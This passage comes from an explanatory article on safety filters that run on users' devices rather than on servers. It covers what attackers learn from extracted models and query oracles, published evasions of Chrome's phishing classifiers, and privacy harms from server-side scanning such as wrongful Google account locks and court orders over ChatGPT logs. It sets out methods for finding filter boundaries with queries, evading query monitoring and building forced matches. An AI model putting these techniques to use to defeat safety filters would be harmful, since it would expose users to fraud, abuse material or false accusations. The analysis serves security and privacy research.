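# Safety filters that run on the user's device: the privacy they protect and the access they give attackers

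## What an on-device filter is and what an attacker can learn from it

An on-device filter is a program on a user's phone or computer that classifies content and then warns the user, blocks the content or reports it. It may check photographs, text messages, web pages or a chatbot's answers for nudity, scams or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A server-side filter runs the same kind of check on the provider's computers, which must receive the content first. Providers have historically filtered on their servers, where they have ample computing power and human moderators to settle doubtful cases.

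Two developments have pushed the check towards the device. Messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo, so providers can no longer read the messages their servers carry. Phones also gained chips that run AI models quickly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 research papers, gives security, privacy, speed and bandwidth as the reasons developers increasingly run models locally.

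Putting the filter on the device also gives it to everyone who owns the device, including people who want to defeat it. How much this helps them depends on which parts of the filter are on the device and what the device shows them.

### The path of one image

Suppose a messaging app with a nudity filter receives a photograph. The app first decodes the file, shrinks the picture to a fixed size and rescales the colour values, because the model accepts only a grid of numbers of one shape. The model then computes a score from the grid through a long series of multiplications and additions. The coefficients, called weights, come from training on labelled examples. The app compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the filter acts. If the score is 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.8, the filter flags the picture. The app then blurs it and shows a warning, refuses to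 open it, or sends a report to somebody.

Filters that search for particular known images compute a perceptual hash instead of a score. This hash is a short code that is the same or nearly the same for images that look alike, and the filter compares it with a blocklist of such codes. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) define the rule using a hash function h, a distance measure d, a set of known images X₁ to X_N and a threshold T. The filter flags an image X if d(h(X), h(Xᵢ)) ≤ T for at least one i. A small distance therefore triggers this filter, whereas a high score triggers one based on a classifier.

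No threshold removes both kinds of error. A larger T catches more altered copies of the listed images but also flags more unrelated pictures. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) made the same trade-off with spam filters, choosing thresholds at which they wrongly flagged 10 percent of the legitimate mail in the test set. An attacker can aim for either error, by altering content the filter should catch so that it passes (evasion) or by altering harmless content so that the filter flags it (a forced match). A provider who moves the threshold to make one attack harder generally makes the other easier.

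If the content is to stay on the device, the preparation code and the model have to be there too. Other parts, such as a blocklist, can be kept elsewhere. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of moderation in encrypted services, describes the simplest arrangement: every device stores the full set of hashes, which a malicious user could then discover. Cryptographic protocols can keep the list on the server instead. Scheffler and Mayer's survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2023) calls this property server privacy: the device takes part in the comparison, but its owner does not learn the provider's secret. The survey rejects sending the hash of every message to the server, because the provider could then check anyone's messages for any picture, such as a political meme.

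The threshold and the verdict can also stay off the device. A phone can produce an encrypted result that only the provider can open, as in Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on the iPhone. The provider handles human review and contact with the police either way. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) predicts that suspect material from a phone would usually get a second automated scan on a server and then perhaps go to a person. But it also notes that at least part of the scanning algorithm has to run on the phone, and that whatever runs there may become public.

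### Holding the weights, seeing the verdict

Two kinds of access matter here, and people often confuse them. White-box access means having the model's weights and structure, which lets an attacker calculate the effect of any change to an input. Query access, or black-box access, means being able to submit inputs and see the outputs, but not the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves "white-box" for attackers who know everything, including the training data, and would call someone who has only extracted a model from a phone a gray-box attacker. This difference usually matters little for evading a filter, because the calculation requires the weights but not the training images.

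An oracle is anything that reveals whether an input would trigger the filter, such as a blurred picture, a warning on the screen or a message that fails to arrive. Some oracles return the filter's score, which lets the attacker see whether a change to the input brings it closer to triggering the filter. Others return only yes or no. A filter can expose its weights, its verdict, both or neither.

| | Verdict visible | Verdict hidden |
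|---|---|---|
| Weights known | The attacker calculates what a change will do and confirms it on a device | The attacker calculates the model's output but does not learn whether it led to a match |
| Weights hidden | The attacker estimates the boundary by repeated queries, which nobody else need see | The attacker is left with guesswork, substitute models and late signs such as a closed account |

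The top left cell describes an ordinary local classifier that ships as a readable file and shows a warning. An attacker can work offline, reading the full calculation and checking the result by seeing whether the warning appears.

In the top right cell, the verdict is hidden only if the device lacks the model, the threshold or the blocklist, because anyone who holds all three can work out the verdict. The missing piece is typically the blocklist. An attacker can then compute the hash of any picture but cannot tell whether that hash is on the list. Keeping the list off the device protects the list better than it prevents evasion, because someone who has a picture and good reason to think it is listed can measure how far an alteration moves its hash without seeing a verdict. They still cannot be sure that the alteration was enough, and a wrong guess may lead to a report.

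Designers are most likely to misjudge the bottom left cell. Suppose a manufacturer keeps the model's weights safe by sealing them inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor meant to hide code and data from the rest of the machine. The phone's owner can still feed it as many pictures as they like and see which ones it blurs, which makes the filter an oracle. The formal definition of server privacy in Scheffler and Mayer allows this, since the user of a perfectly private scheme learns "only the responses to chosen content".

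The bottom right cell comes closest to a silent filter on a server. An attacker there can still train a substitute model, use full white-box access to it to work out an alteration, and try the result on the real target. Alterations that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task, which NIST's taxonomy calls transferability. Without a verdict from the target, though, the attacker has no quick way to tell whether the alteration worked.

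### A filter with two features

An invented filter, small enough to work by hand, shows the difference between calculating and estimating. It measures two features of an image, a and b, each on a scale from 0 to 10, computes the score 3a + 4b, and flags any image that scores above 30. An image with a = 6 and b = 5 scores 18 + 20 = 38, so the filter flags it.

Someone who holds the weights can work out, without any queries, how far the image is over the threshold and what changes would bring it down. Its score of 38 is 8 points above the threshold of 30. Lowd and Meek call this difference the gap, |w·x − T|, where w stands for the weights and x for the features. Dividing the gap by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a distance of 1.6, the smallest combined change in the two features that brings the image down to the threshold. Because b has the larger weight, lowering it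 by 2 would be enough on its own, while a alone would have to fall by about 2.67.

An attacker who sees only yes or no learns that the image is over the threshold, and would get the same answer for a score of 31 or 70. To find where the answer changes, the attacker has to submit variants of the image. With a held at 6, the filter passes b = 0 and b = 2.5 and flags b = 3.75 and b = 3.125, so the crossing point lies between 2.5 and 3.125. Each answer halves the remaining range, and after ten halvings the range is narrower than 0.005. Finding the crossing point for a takes about as many queries again. These twenty or so queries, in place of one subtraction, give the ratio of the weights, 4 to 3. The attacker can't learn more than the ratio from such answers, but doesn't need to, because multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same number changes no verdict.

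Real filters have many more features, and Lowd and Meek worked out how the number of queries an attacker needs grows as a result. For linear filters whose features vary continuously, they proved that an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that gets an input past the filter, using a polynomial number of queries, meaning one that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem rather than exponentially. Features that are simply present or absent, like words in an email, are harder. Deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving. But the attacker doesn't have to decide this, because if all word changes count equally, a polynomial number of queries is still enough to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

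Lowd and Meek then tried this on two kinds of spam filter trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with almost 290,000 features. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the simulated attacker could use, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. The medians exclude runs that never got started, which made up 16 percent for one kind of filter and 28 percent for the other. However, they designed the procedure to make proofs easier rather than to use few queries, and they say an attacker who knows the domain could manage with far fewer.

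Published estimates of how many queries an attacker needs to fool today's neural networks differ. NIST says recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that attacks which see only the final label often need up to tens of thousands. The number depends on the method, the model and how small the alteration has to be, so neither figure can be applied directly to a particular filter.

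### Who counts the queries

An attack that needs thousands of queries is hard to carry out against a filter on a server, because the provider sees every query. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue that researchers should focus on how many queries are flagged, not on the total. A harmless upload carries almost no risk for an attacker, but a flagged one can lead to throttling, suspension or the loss of the account. More than half of the queries made by existing attacks were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that attackers can reduce that share, so the provider's monitoring makes these attacks harder but not impossible.

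Providers can also look for patterns of probing. An attacker searching for a filter's boundary sends many nearly identical inputs in a row, choosing each one based on the last answer. Lee and colleagues built a detector that uses both traits. It caught up to 100 percent of the probing by four known attacks, with a false alarm rate of at most 6 percent. Such detection can help providers, but it has limits. At a 6 percent false alarm rate, automatic bans on a service with millions of users would hit many innocent people, and attackers can spread their queries over several accounts.

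A person who probes a filter on their own phone faces none of this, because the phone can be offline, no account is at stake, and the provider has no log. If the phone ran ten checks a second, it would get through Lowd and Meek's 261,000 queries in a little over seven hours. Sealing the model in hardware doesn't change this, and Debenedetti and colleagues list hardware-protected models in the attacker's possession among the natural targets for query attacks. A manufacturer could in principle make the sealed hardware limit queries, much as a lock screen limits passcode guesses. But a nudity filter that stopped working after a few hundred pictures would fail people who are sent that many unwanted ones.

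### Three people with different aims

How an attacker can use this access depends on who the attacker is. The device's owner has the easiest job and often needs none of it. An owner who does not want a filter can switch it off where the settings allow, or use another device. Abelson and colleagues observe that if the filter is inside one app, avoiding it can be as simple as moving from WhatsApp to Signal. Most people will stay on the app their friends use, but a motivated group will move. The owner is an adversary only when the filter serves somebody else's purpose, such as a parent's or a government's, and not when it protects the owner, as a scam warning does.

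A remote sender, such as a fraudster who wants a message to reach a stranger's screen without a warning, cannot touch the stranger's phone but can install the same app on their own phone and study the filter there. Lowd and Meek assumed this set-up in 2005, when their simulated spammer sent trial messages to a test account behind the target's filter. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI models in phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rate attacks on the stored model as comparatively practical because attackers work on an installation they control.

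Huang and colleagues caution that having the model does not by itself let an attacker exploit the system, a point often overlooked in warnings about extracted models. The attacker must still get a doctored input into someone else's copy, and on a phone the user normally decides what goes into a model. They have in mind apps such as one that examines a photograph of the user's own skin. The caution applies much less to a filter on incoming messages, which exists because the sender supplies the input.

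The third adversary wants an innocent person flagged. This attacker uses a forced match, a picture that sets off the filter but looks harmless, so the victim keeps it. Abelson and colleagues point out that harassers have already done this manually to some journalists, by sending them CSAM and then tipping off the police, and that automatic reports might let attackers do it on a larger scale. Forced matches sent in bulk could also overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. An attacker could try all this against a server-side filter too, but having a copy of the filter lets them test the picture beforehand. The amount of harm depends on what checks take place between the match and any consequences. A human reviewer should dismiss a harmless picture, but will have seen someone's private picture in the process.

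### One model on millions of devices

A provider normally ships the same weights to every device of a given kind, so that it has only one model to train, test and update. An attacker who extracts the model from one phone therefore has the model used on all phones of that kind. The attacker can test alterations on their own device, and one that gets an image past the filter there should also work on other people's devices, as long as they run the same version and prepare the image in the same way. The attacker may also be able to reuse an alteration on other images. NIST describes universal perturbations, which are single small changes that cause errors on most images they are added to and that carry over to some extent between models of different design.

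Abelson and colleagues recommend varying the algorithms across users where possible, so that a single failure does not affect everyone. The advice is sound, but the provider would have to train and test several models, and the benefit would be reduced because an attack developed against one model can also work on others. A provider can also replace an extracted model through an update, but only on phones that receive updates, and many Android makers stop patching phones that they no longer sell. A provider with a server-side filter can change it for everybody at once.

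Researchers have put little effort into defending against evasion and forced matches. In the literature that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, about a third of the papers on attacks concern adversarial inputs, which include both, but none of the papers on defences address them. Half of the defences protect the model as intellectual property. A provider can keep a competitor from copying a model and still fail to keep a fraudster from probing it, as the bottom left cell of the table shows.

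### Who receives the verdict

Some on-device filters, such as those that sort spam or put a warning over a blurred picture, show their result only to the user. Others report it to a third party, such as a parent, the provider or the police. Client-side scanning is the usual name for checking content on the device before it is encrypted and blocking or reporting matches on someone else's behalf. Abelson and colleagues argue that it differs from antivirus software and ad blockers because it acts against the user instead of protecting them.

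Scheffler and Mayer classify filtering schemes by what they reveal about messages. A scheme has full client privacy if it gives the provider and other outsiders no new information about any message. It has partial client privacy if that holds for every message except those in a class the filter is designed to detect. The weakness of partial privacy is that the filter may also flag messages outside the intended class, and each false positive exposes an innocent message. Nearly all the spam and malware designs they surveyed had full client privacy. Of eight proposals mainly about child safety, two had full client privacy, two had partial, and four left the question open.

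This choice affects both the user's privacy and what attackers can learn. A warning that only the user sees is the most private outcome, but anyone with a copy of the app can use the app as an oracle, testing content to see whether the filter flags it. To hide the verdict from attackers, the provider must also hide it from users and send it elsewhere, out of the user's control. If a sender evades a filter that only warns the user, that user sees something unpleasant or loses money to fraud, and a forced match causes a needless warning. A forced match is more serious when the filter reports, because it can lead to an accusation.

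Scheffler and Mayer, citing Abelson and colleagues, note that a provider could turn a fully private filter already on a phone into a reporting one. A small code change would send detections to the server instead of keeping them on the device. They rate the risk of expanded surveillance as lower for private filters than for reporting ones, but not zero.

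## What users give up when the check runs on a server

Nearly everything a server-side filter receives is harmless. The check takes moments, but the provider often keeps the content longer, either to store it for the user or to supply the service. How much privacy users lose then depends on how long the provider keeps the content, which employees and contractors can read it, and who can make the provider hand it over.

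### Photographs for a doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to keep track of the problem, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which worked. The father's Android phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), the fullest account of the case, identifies him only as Mark.

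Mark's photos were new, so they could not have been on any list of known abuse images. Google flagged them with a classifier it had developed in 2018 to recognise abuse images nobody had reported before. When a human moderator confirms such a finding, Google locks the account, searches it for more material and, as federal law requires, reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. In Mark's account, the reviewers also objected to a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video, but he thought it sounded like a morning with his wife and son.

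Within a week, the police had searched Mark's account under a warrant that covered his internet searches, location history, messages and every stored file. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google refused to restore the account even after Mark sent it the police report. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier, and without it he could not receive the codes he needed to log in to other accounts. A father in Houston had a similar experience a day later. The police cleared him too, and Google stood by its decisions in both cases.

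Neither father recovered his account, according to an update from the Times reporter in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, though one got back some data that Google had given to the police. After the Times story, Google promised suspended users an appeals process and fuller explanations, as Douek and Stamos noted on their podcast. Press attention seems to have worked better than appeals. Tsai (2023), in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, quotes the case of a Colorado mother whose nine-year-old had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. She waited four months, and Google reinstated her only after the Times raised the matter. Another mother, whose story ran in the NZ Herald, tried for more than a month to get her account back, and Google restored it a day after a reporter asked about it. Courts have offered little help. Goldman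 (2024), in *Google Can Terminate Account Based on CSAM Allegations*, describes a similar lawsuit that failed. Google now says it may respond with a warning or a partial restriction instead of closing the account.

Human reviewers are supposed to correct a classifier's mistakes, but in this case they upheld one. Google's head of child safety operations said the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photos. The nurse's request for the photos would have cleared Mark, but the photos didn't show it. The same classifier on his phone would have made the same mistake, but if the result had been shown only to Mark, the only consequence would have been a needless warning.

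Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* claims an "incredibly low false positive rate", but attributes it to matching against confirmed abuse images, which is not how Google found Mark's photos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes such scanning, cites two other figures. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 after matches with known material, and manual review confirmed only 31. Facebook studied 150 reported accounts and judged that 75 percent had shared the images without malice, for instance out of outrage. EFF presents both as evidence of inaccurate scanning, but the Facebook figure is about people's motives and doesn't show that the filter misread the images.

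### Hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia

A filter can also identify abuse material correctly and still lead the police to an innocent person. In 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because someone else had taken over the suspects' social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. Automated detection flagged the posts, and a prosecutor had to read each referral before dropping it. The figure comes from Markus Hartmann, head of the state's central cybercrime unit, and appears in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, a September 2026 opinion article in Internet Policy Review. No second source confirms it.

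The unit's thirteen prosecutors for this work completed roughly 11,600 investigations against identified suspects and 3,200 against unidentified ones in 2025, or more than 1,100 per prosecutor. If 2024 was similar, they turned away about one mistaken referral for every six investigations they finished. Those referrals took up the prosecutors' time, and officials handled some 2,300 people's details in connection with a serious crime because of what a hijacker did.

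The same unit has tested classifiers on material that police had already seized, and they wrongly flagged 5 to 7 percent of harmless files, including images of flowers. The unit tunes these research systems to miss as little as possible, so the rate is a poor guide to commercial filters. An investigator with one suspect's hard drive can look through the false alarms, but at that rate a service that receives a million harmless photos a day would have to review at least 50,000 of them.

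### The ChatGPT logs

People tell ChatGPT about their health, work and relationships, and OpenAI's servers receive every prompt because the model that writes the answers runs there. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI normally deletes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep it for legal or security reasons.

A copyright lawsuit suspended that rule in 2025. The New York Times and other publishers, who accuse OpenAI of misusing their articles, wanted the chats as evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the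 free, paid consumer and Team versions and most use by outside developers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers whose contracts say that OpenAI stores nothing. Those developers' users were the best protected, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties (summarised in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The saved chats date from April to September 2025, and OpenAI said that October that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them.

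By then the publishers also wanted to read older conversations. They had first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges considered the smaller number of chats, the removal of personal details and a protective order enough protection. Stein also rejected a comparison with secret wiretaps, because ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily.

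OpenAI drew the 20 million chats at random from consumer conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. The publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants may read them under controls that, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, limit copying and printing. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked for sanctions, alleging among other things that OpenAI had deleted billions of relevant conversations or made them unsearchable. OpenAI denies this, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. Deleting chats protects users, but a company that does so during a lawsuit may be accused of destroying evidence.

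The chats were on OpenAI's servers because ChatGPT runs there, not because of a safety filter. Even with a filter on the user's phone, the chats would have gone to those servers unless the chatbot itself also ran on the phone.

### Who reads a flagged conversation

OpenAI runs safety filters on these conversations, and people read some of what the filters flag. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash matching, examine what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then review a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, pass it on for deeper investigation or ban the user, who can appeal.

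OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies this standard flexibly, because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a time in the chat. In August 2025 it had said only that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, in a passage that Al-Sibai quoted in Futurism. At that time it did not automatically refer users who threatened only themselves, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Parents with an account linked to a teenager's may also get an alert about signs of acute distress, but not the conversation. OpenAI's April statement gives no number of referrals, so outsiders cannot tell how often the police receive a chat or how often the reviewers were wrong.

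Other people read chats for reasons unrelated to safety. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI pays contractors to rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors do not see usernames, but they may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the user lives. OpenAI first uses a model to remove personal information from the text, but acknowledges that the model can miss some. Two users have since proposed a class action over the practice, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

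### What a filter on the server does better

A provider that filters on its own servers keeps the filter's weights secret, limits and logs queries, and can change the filter within hours without waiting for users to install an update. It can also look for patterns across multiple messages and phones. OpenAI says some risks appear only as a pattern across several conversations, and that it looks for other accounts of a user it has banned. An on-device filter that judges each picture separately cannot detect these patterns or linked accounts.

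Server-side checks also supply much of what the police know about abuse images online. The New York Times noted that the classifier that flagged Mark's photos can also find pictures of unknown victims, whom the authorities might then be able to rescue. A filter that warns only the user would not alert the authorities to these victims. When EU law first barred providers from voluntary scanning, in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

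NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports to its tip line that year. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of them. Staff escalated more than 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the others were of little use. More than 10 percent of the companies' reports had too little information to establish where the offence took place. Amazon sent over 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in AI training data, none with information that could lead to an offender or a victim. Only 48 percent of the reported images were unique.

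NCMEC says it referred more than 18.8 million reports to law enforcement and classed more than 4.5 million as informational. Together these exceed the total by about two million, and NCMEC does not explain the difference. It also warns in *Data Insights* that its figures measure reporting, not how common abuse is, and the figures don't count convictions. The Times found that the sons of Mark and the Houston father were among the more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" that the tip line announced for 2021, so the figures most often cited as successes include known mistakes.

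### What a local check takes off the server

Moving the check to the phone removes one reason to send the content to a server, but there may be others. Google had Mark's photos because his phone backed them up, so it would have had them wherever the filter ran, unless he had encrypted the backup with a key that Google did not hold. The privacy gain is greatest for content that the provider has no other need to read, such as end-to-end encrypted messages or pictures that never leave the phone. If the filter shows its result only to the user, the provider has no readable copy of that content to store, show to contractors or produce under a court order, though the police can still seize the phone.

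Moving the check between the server and the device mostly doesn't change who holds the metadata, which is the information about a message other than its content. A messaging service has to know which account a message is for, and it normally learns when the message was sent and from which network address. Other services on the same account also keep records. The warrant for Mark's account covered his searches and location history, which a photo filter never scans.

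A filter that reports its matches also sends out some of the content it was meant to keep private. A thief who logs into a stolen account on another phone could still trigger a report that names the account's owner. In November 2025, OpenAI said it was developing fully automated safety checks and client-side encryption that would make ChatGPT conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. Since ChatGPT runs on servers, a server would still have to process the readable text, perhaps in a private cloud that keeps the operator's staff out. Threats to life, plans to harm others and cybersecurity threats could still go to a small team of human reviewers, but OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how they would read a conversation that the company cannot open.

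## Classifiers extracted from browsers and phone apps

Phishing pages imitate the login page of a bank or another company to steal passwords. Google Chrome checks for them partly on the user's computer, so it doesn't have to send Google every page the user visits. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered this local classifier in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016) and used what they learned to get phishing pages past it. More than a billion people were using the classifier, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attacked ones built for experiments.

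### Inside Chrome's phishing filter

In the version they studied, Chrome first looked up a page's address in two blocklists of known malicious sites. If the address was on neither, the classifier examined the address, the structure of the page and its words. It had 2,130 scoring rules, each with a weight that was positive for signs of phishing and negative for signs of a legitimate page. A rule's contribution was its weight multiplied by the values of its features, which ran from 0 to 1, so a rule with a missing feature contributed nothing. Chrome added the contributions to get a total, L, and converted it into a score between 0 and 1:

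score = e^L / (1 + e^L)

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, which was the threshold.

Google tried to hide what the rules looked for by storing each feature only as a cryptographic hash, a one-way code that, unlike a perceptual hash, changes completely when its input changes slightly. Liang and colleagues could still read all the weights, and they recovered 815 of the 1,009 features. This gave them 1,807 of the rules (84.8 percent) in full and another 196 in part, leaving 127 hidden. Hashing gave little protection because most of the features were ordinary words and pieces of web addresses, which an outsider can guess.

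They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 got past the filter in the latest version of Chrome. Either adding features with negative weights or removing features with positive weights was enough on its own. A copy of Chase Bank's login page originally scored 0.9986, which corresponds to a total of about 6.6. Adding six terms lowered the score to 0.2784, a total of about −0.95.

If the local classifier gave a page a score of at least 0.5, Chrome sent the page's address to Google's Safe Browsing servers and blocked the page only if they confirmed the suspicion. If the score was lower, Chrome treated the page as legitimate and did not contact the servers, which protected the user's privacy. The servers could correct false alarms, including forced matches, but not evasions, because they never received the address of a page that evaded the local classifier.

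Liang and colleagues considered several defences, including features that are harder to guess, closed source code and obfuscated code. They concluded that each would slow attackers but none would stop them, because the classifier has to run on a machine the attacker controls. They tested the altered pages on their own server, so the experiment shows that evasion was possible but not how long such a page would have lasted in use, since Google could still have added its address to a blocklist.

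### The image classifier that followed

Google later added a second local classifier, a neural network that classifies a shrunken screenshot of the page. It produces one score for harmless pages and 18 for types of phishing, each with its own threshold. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, think the 18 types stand for companies that phishers often imitate, such as Microsoft and Netflix. They extracted this model too, and altered 135 real phishing pages that it had caught, all of which then got past it. They found that the method from 2016 still worked on the older classifier.

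Altering a screenshot is harder than adding words to a page, because the visitor sees the result. Miao and colleagues showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located an alteration in 34 percent of their answers about altered pages. They also reported something abnormal in 33 percent of their answers about unaltered pages, so they were often guessing. The group was small, but its members were looking for flaws, unlike most people who open a login page. Preparing a page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor.

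Miao and colleagues found that two simple defences helped. After they retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, it caught the other 85. Smoothing the screenshot to remove fine noise let the original classifier catch 92 of the 135. But they tested both defences only on pages made to fool the undefended classifier, and an attacker could extract the retrained model as well. Miao and colleagues expect attackers to find new methods and recommend retraining the model regularly.

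A filter that skilled attackers can defeat may still stop many less skilled ones. Chrome's phishing protection, including its blocklist, showed more than 3.5 million warnings a week in July 2022.

### Chrome moves the verdict to the server

In May 2025 Google added a language model, Gemini Nano, to Chrome's defenses against tech support scams, which are pages that claim the computer has a virus and urge the visitor to pay for help. The model runs on the user's computer and helps detect these pages. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) gives two reasons for running it locally. The average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, so Google's crawlers often miss it, and some sites show crawlers a different page from the one users see. Because the sites are so short-lived, a phisher who evades the local filter may not need to worry much about the blocklist.

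When a page shows traits typical of these scams, Chrome uses the local model to extract information about it, such as the page's purpose. Chrome sends this output to Safe Browsing, which combines it with other information about the site and decides whether the page is a scam. Chrome does this only for people who have turned on Enhanced Protection, but others benefit when Google adds the sites it finds to its blocklists.

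Someone who extracts Gemini Nano can study the answers it would give about a page, but not how Google weighs them. They can open the page in their own browser to see whether a warning appears, but Google's servers receive the signals from each test. The model never examines a page that lacks the expected traits, a weakness that remains from the 2016 design. Bawa and colleagues say Google is researching protection against prompt injection (text on a page written to manipulate the model) and against evasion through timing.

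Users can't easily tell how local this protection is. Early in 2026, Google gave a test version of Chrome a switch that turns off the local model, according to TechRadar's *You can now turn off the Google Chrome AI model*. That May, heise's *Chrome* reported that Chrome 148 had dropped the words "without sending your data to Google servers" from its description of local AI. The change doesn't prove that Chrome began sending more data. The scam check had been sending the model's answers to Google since 2025, so the old wording already described that feature poorly.

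In October 2026 Google moved more of Chrome's safety checks to its servers. Enhanced Protection can now send them the pages a user visits and the contents of the clipboard, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*. The clipboard check is meant to stop scams that trick people into copying and pasting something harmful. Rijo (2026), in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*, reports that Gemini's page checks are also moving to the server. Li (2026), in *Google says Chrome's Safe Browsing Enhanced Protection mode makes users 10x safer*, repeats Google's claim that the setting makes users ten times safer.

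Chrome's standard setting shares less data than Enhanced Protection. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, Chrome may send a page's full address if the page fails the phishing check. With Enhanced Protection, it also sends addresses and bits of page content when it has no information about a site. The billion people who use Enhanced Protection therefore give up some privacy in exchange for checks that attackers cannot copy and study on their own machines.

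### How many apps leave their models exposed

For *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 popular Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores to find out how well phone apps protect their models. They found machine learning models in 1,468 of the apps. The developers of 602 of these, or 41 percent, had not encrypted the models, so anyone with a copy of the app could read them. Most of these apps had more than ten million installations.

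Sun and colleagues also report that they extracted models from 66 percent of the apps that did use protection. This percentage presumably refers to a smaller group of apps that they ran and tested. It cannot refer to all 866 protected apps, because that would be more than 570 apps, and they say elsewhere that the 18 different models they extracted appear in 347. They give 347 as 43 percent of the protected apps, although it is 40 percent of 866. The lower count of 347 means that 949 of the 1,468 apps, or about 65 percent, contained a model that an outsider could read. Sun and colleagues consider their results a conservative estimate because they deliberately used simple techniques.

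The 18 models were in so many apps because developers often buy a ready-made model from a specialist supplier instead of training their own. Someone who extracts such a model from one app may learn how to fool it in a dozen others, even if those apps come from unrelated companies.

A larger survey from 2024 found lower rates. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, its researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. They extracted about 49 percent of all models, or 34 percent counting each distinct model once. These are shares of models, while Sun and colleagues counted apps, so the lower rates do not show that protection improved. The 2024 survey also found that advanced extraction methods that worked in the lab often failed on real apps.

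An attacker can sometimes use a model without understanding it. In another 2024 study, Ren and colleagues ran the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 percent) outside their normal use. An attacker who can run a filter this way can use it as an oracle, submitting inputs and observing the outputs, even if its weights remain unreadable.

Developers can also compile a model into program code, so that there is no separate model file to copy. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroDeX*, tested this protection on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models. They recovered nearly identical copies of the models in the 88 programs that used full-precision numbers. The other eight used rounded numbers, which save memory and are common on phones, and their copies averaged only 72 percent accuracy. All 96 were laboratory examples rather than installed apps, and none was a safety filter.

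### Attacks with and without the weights

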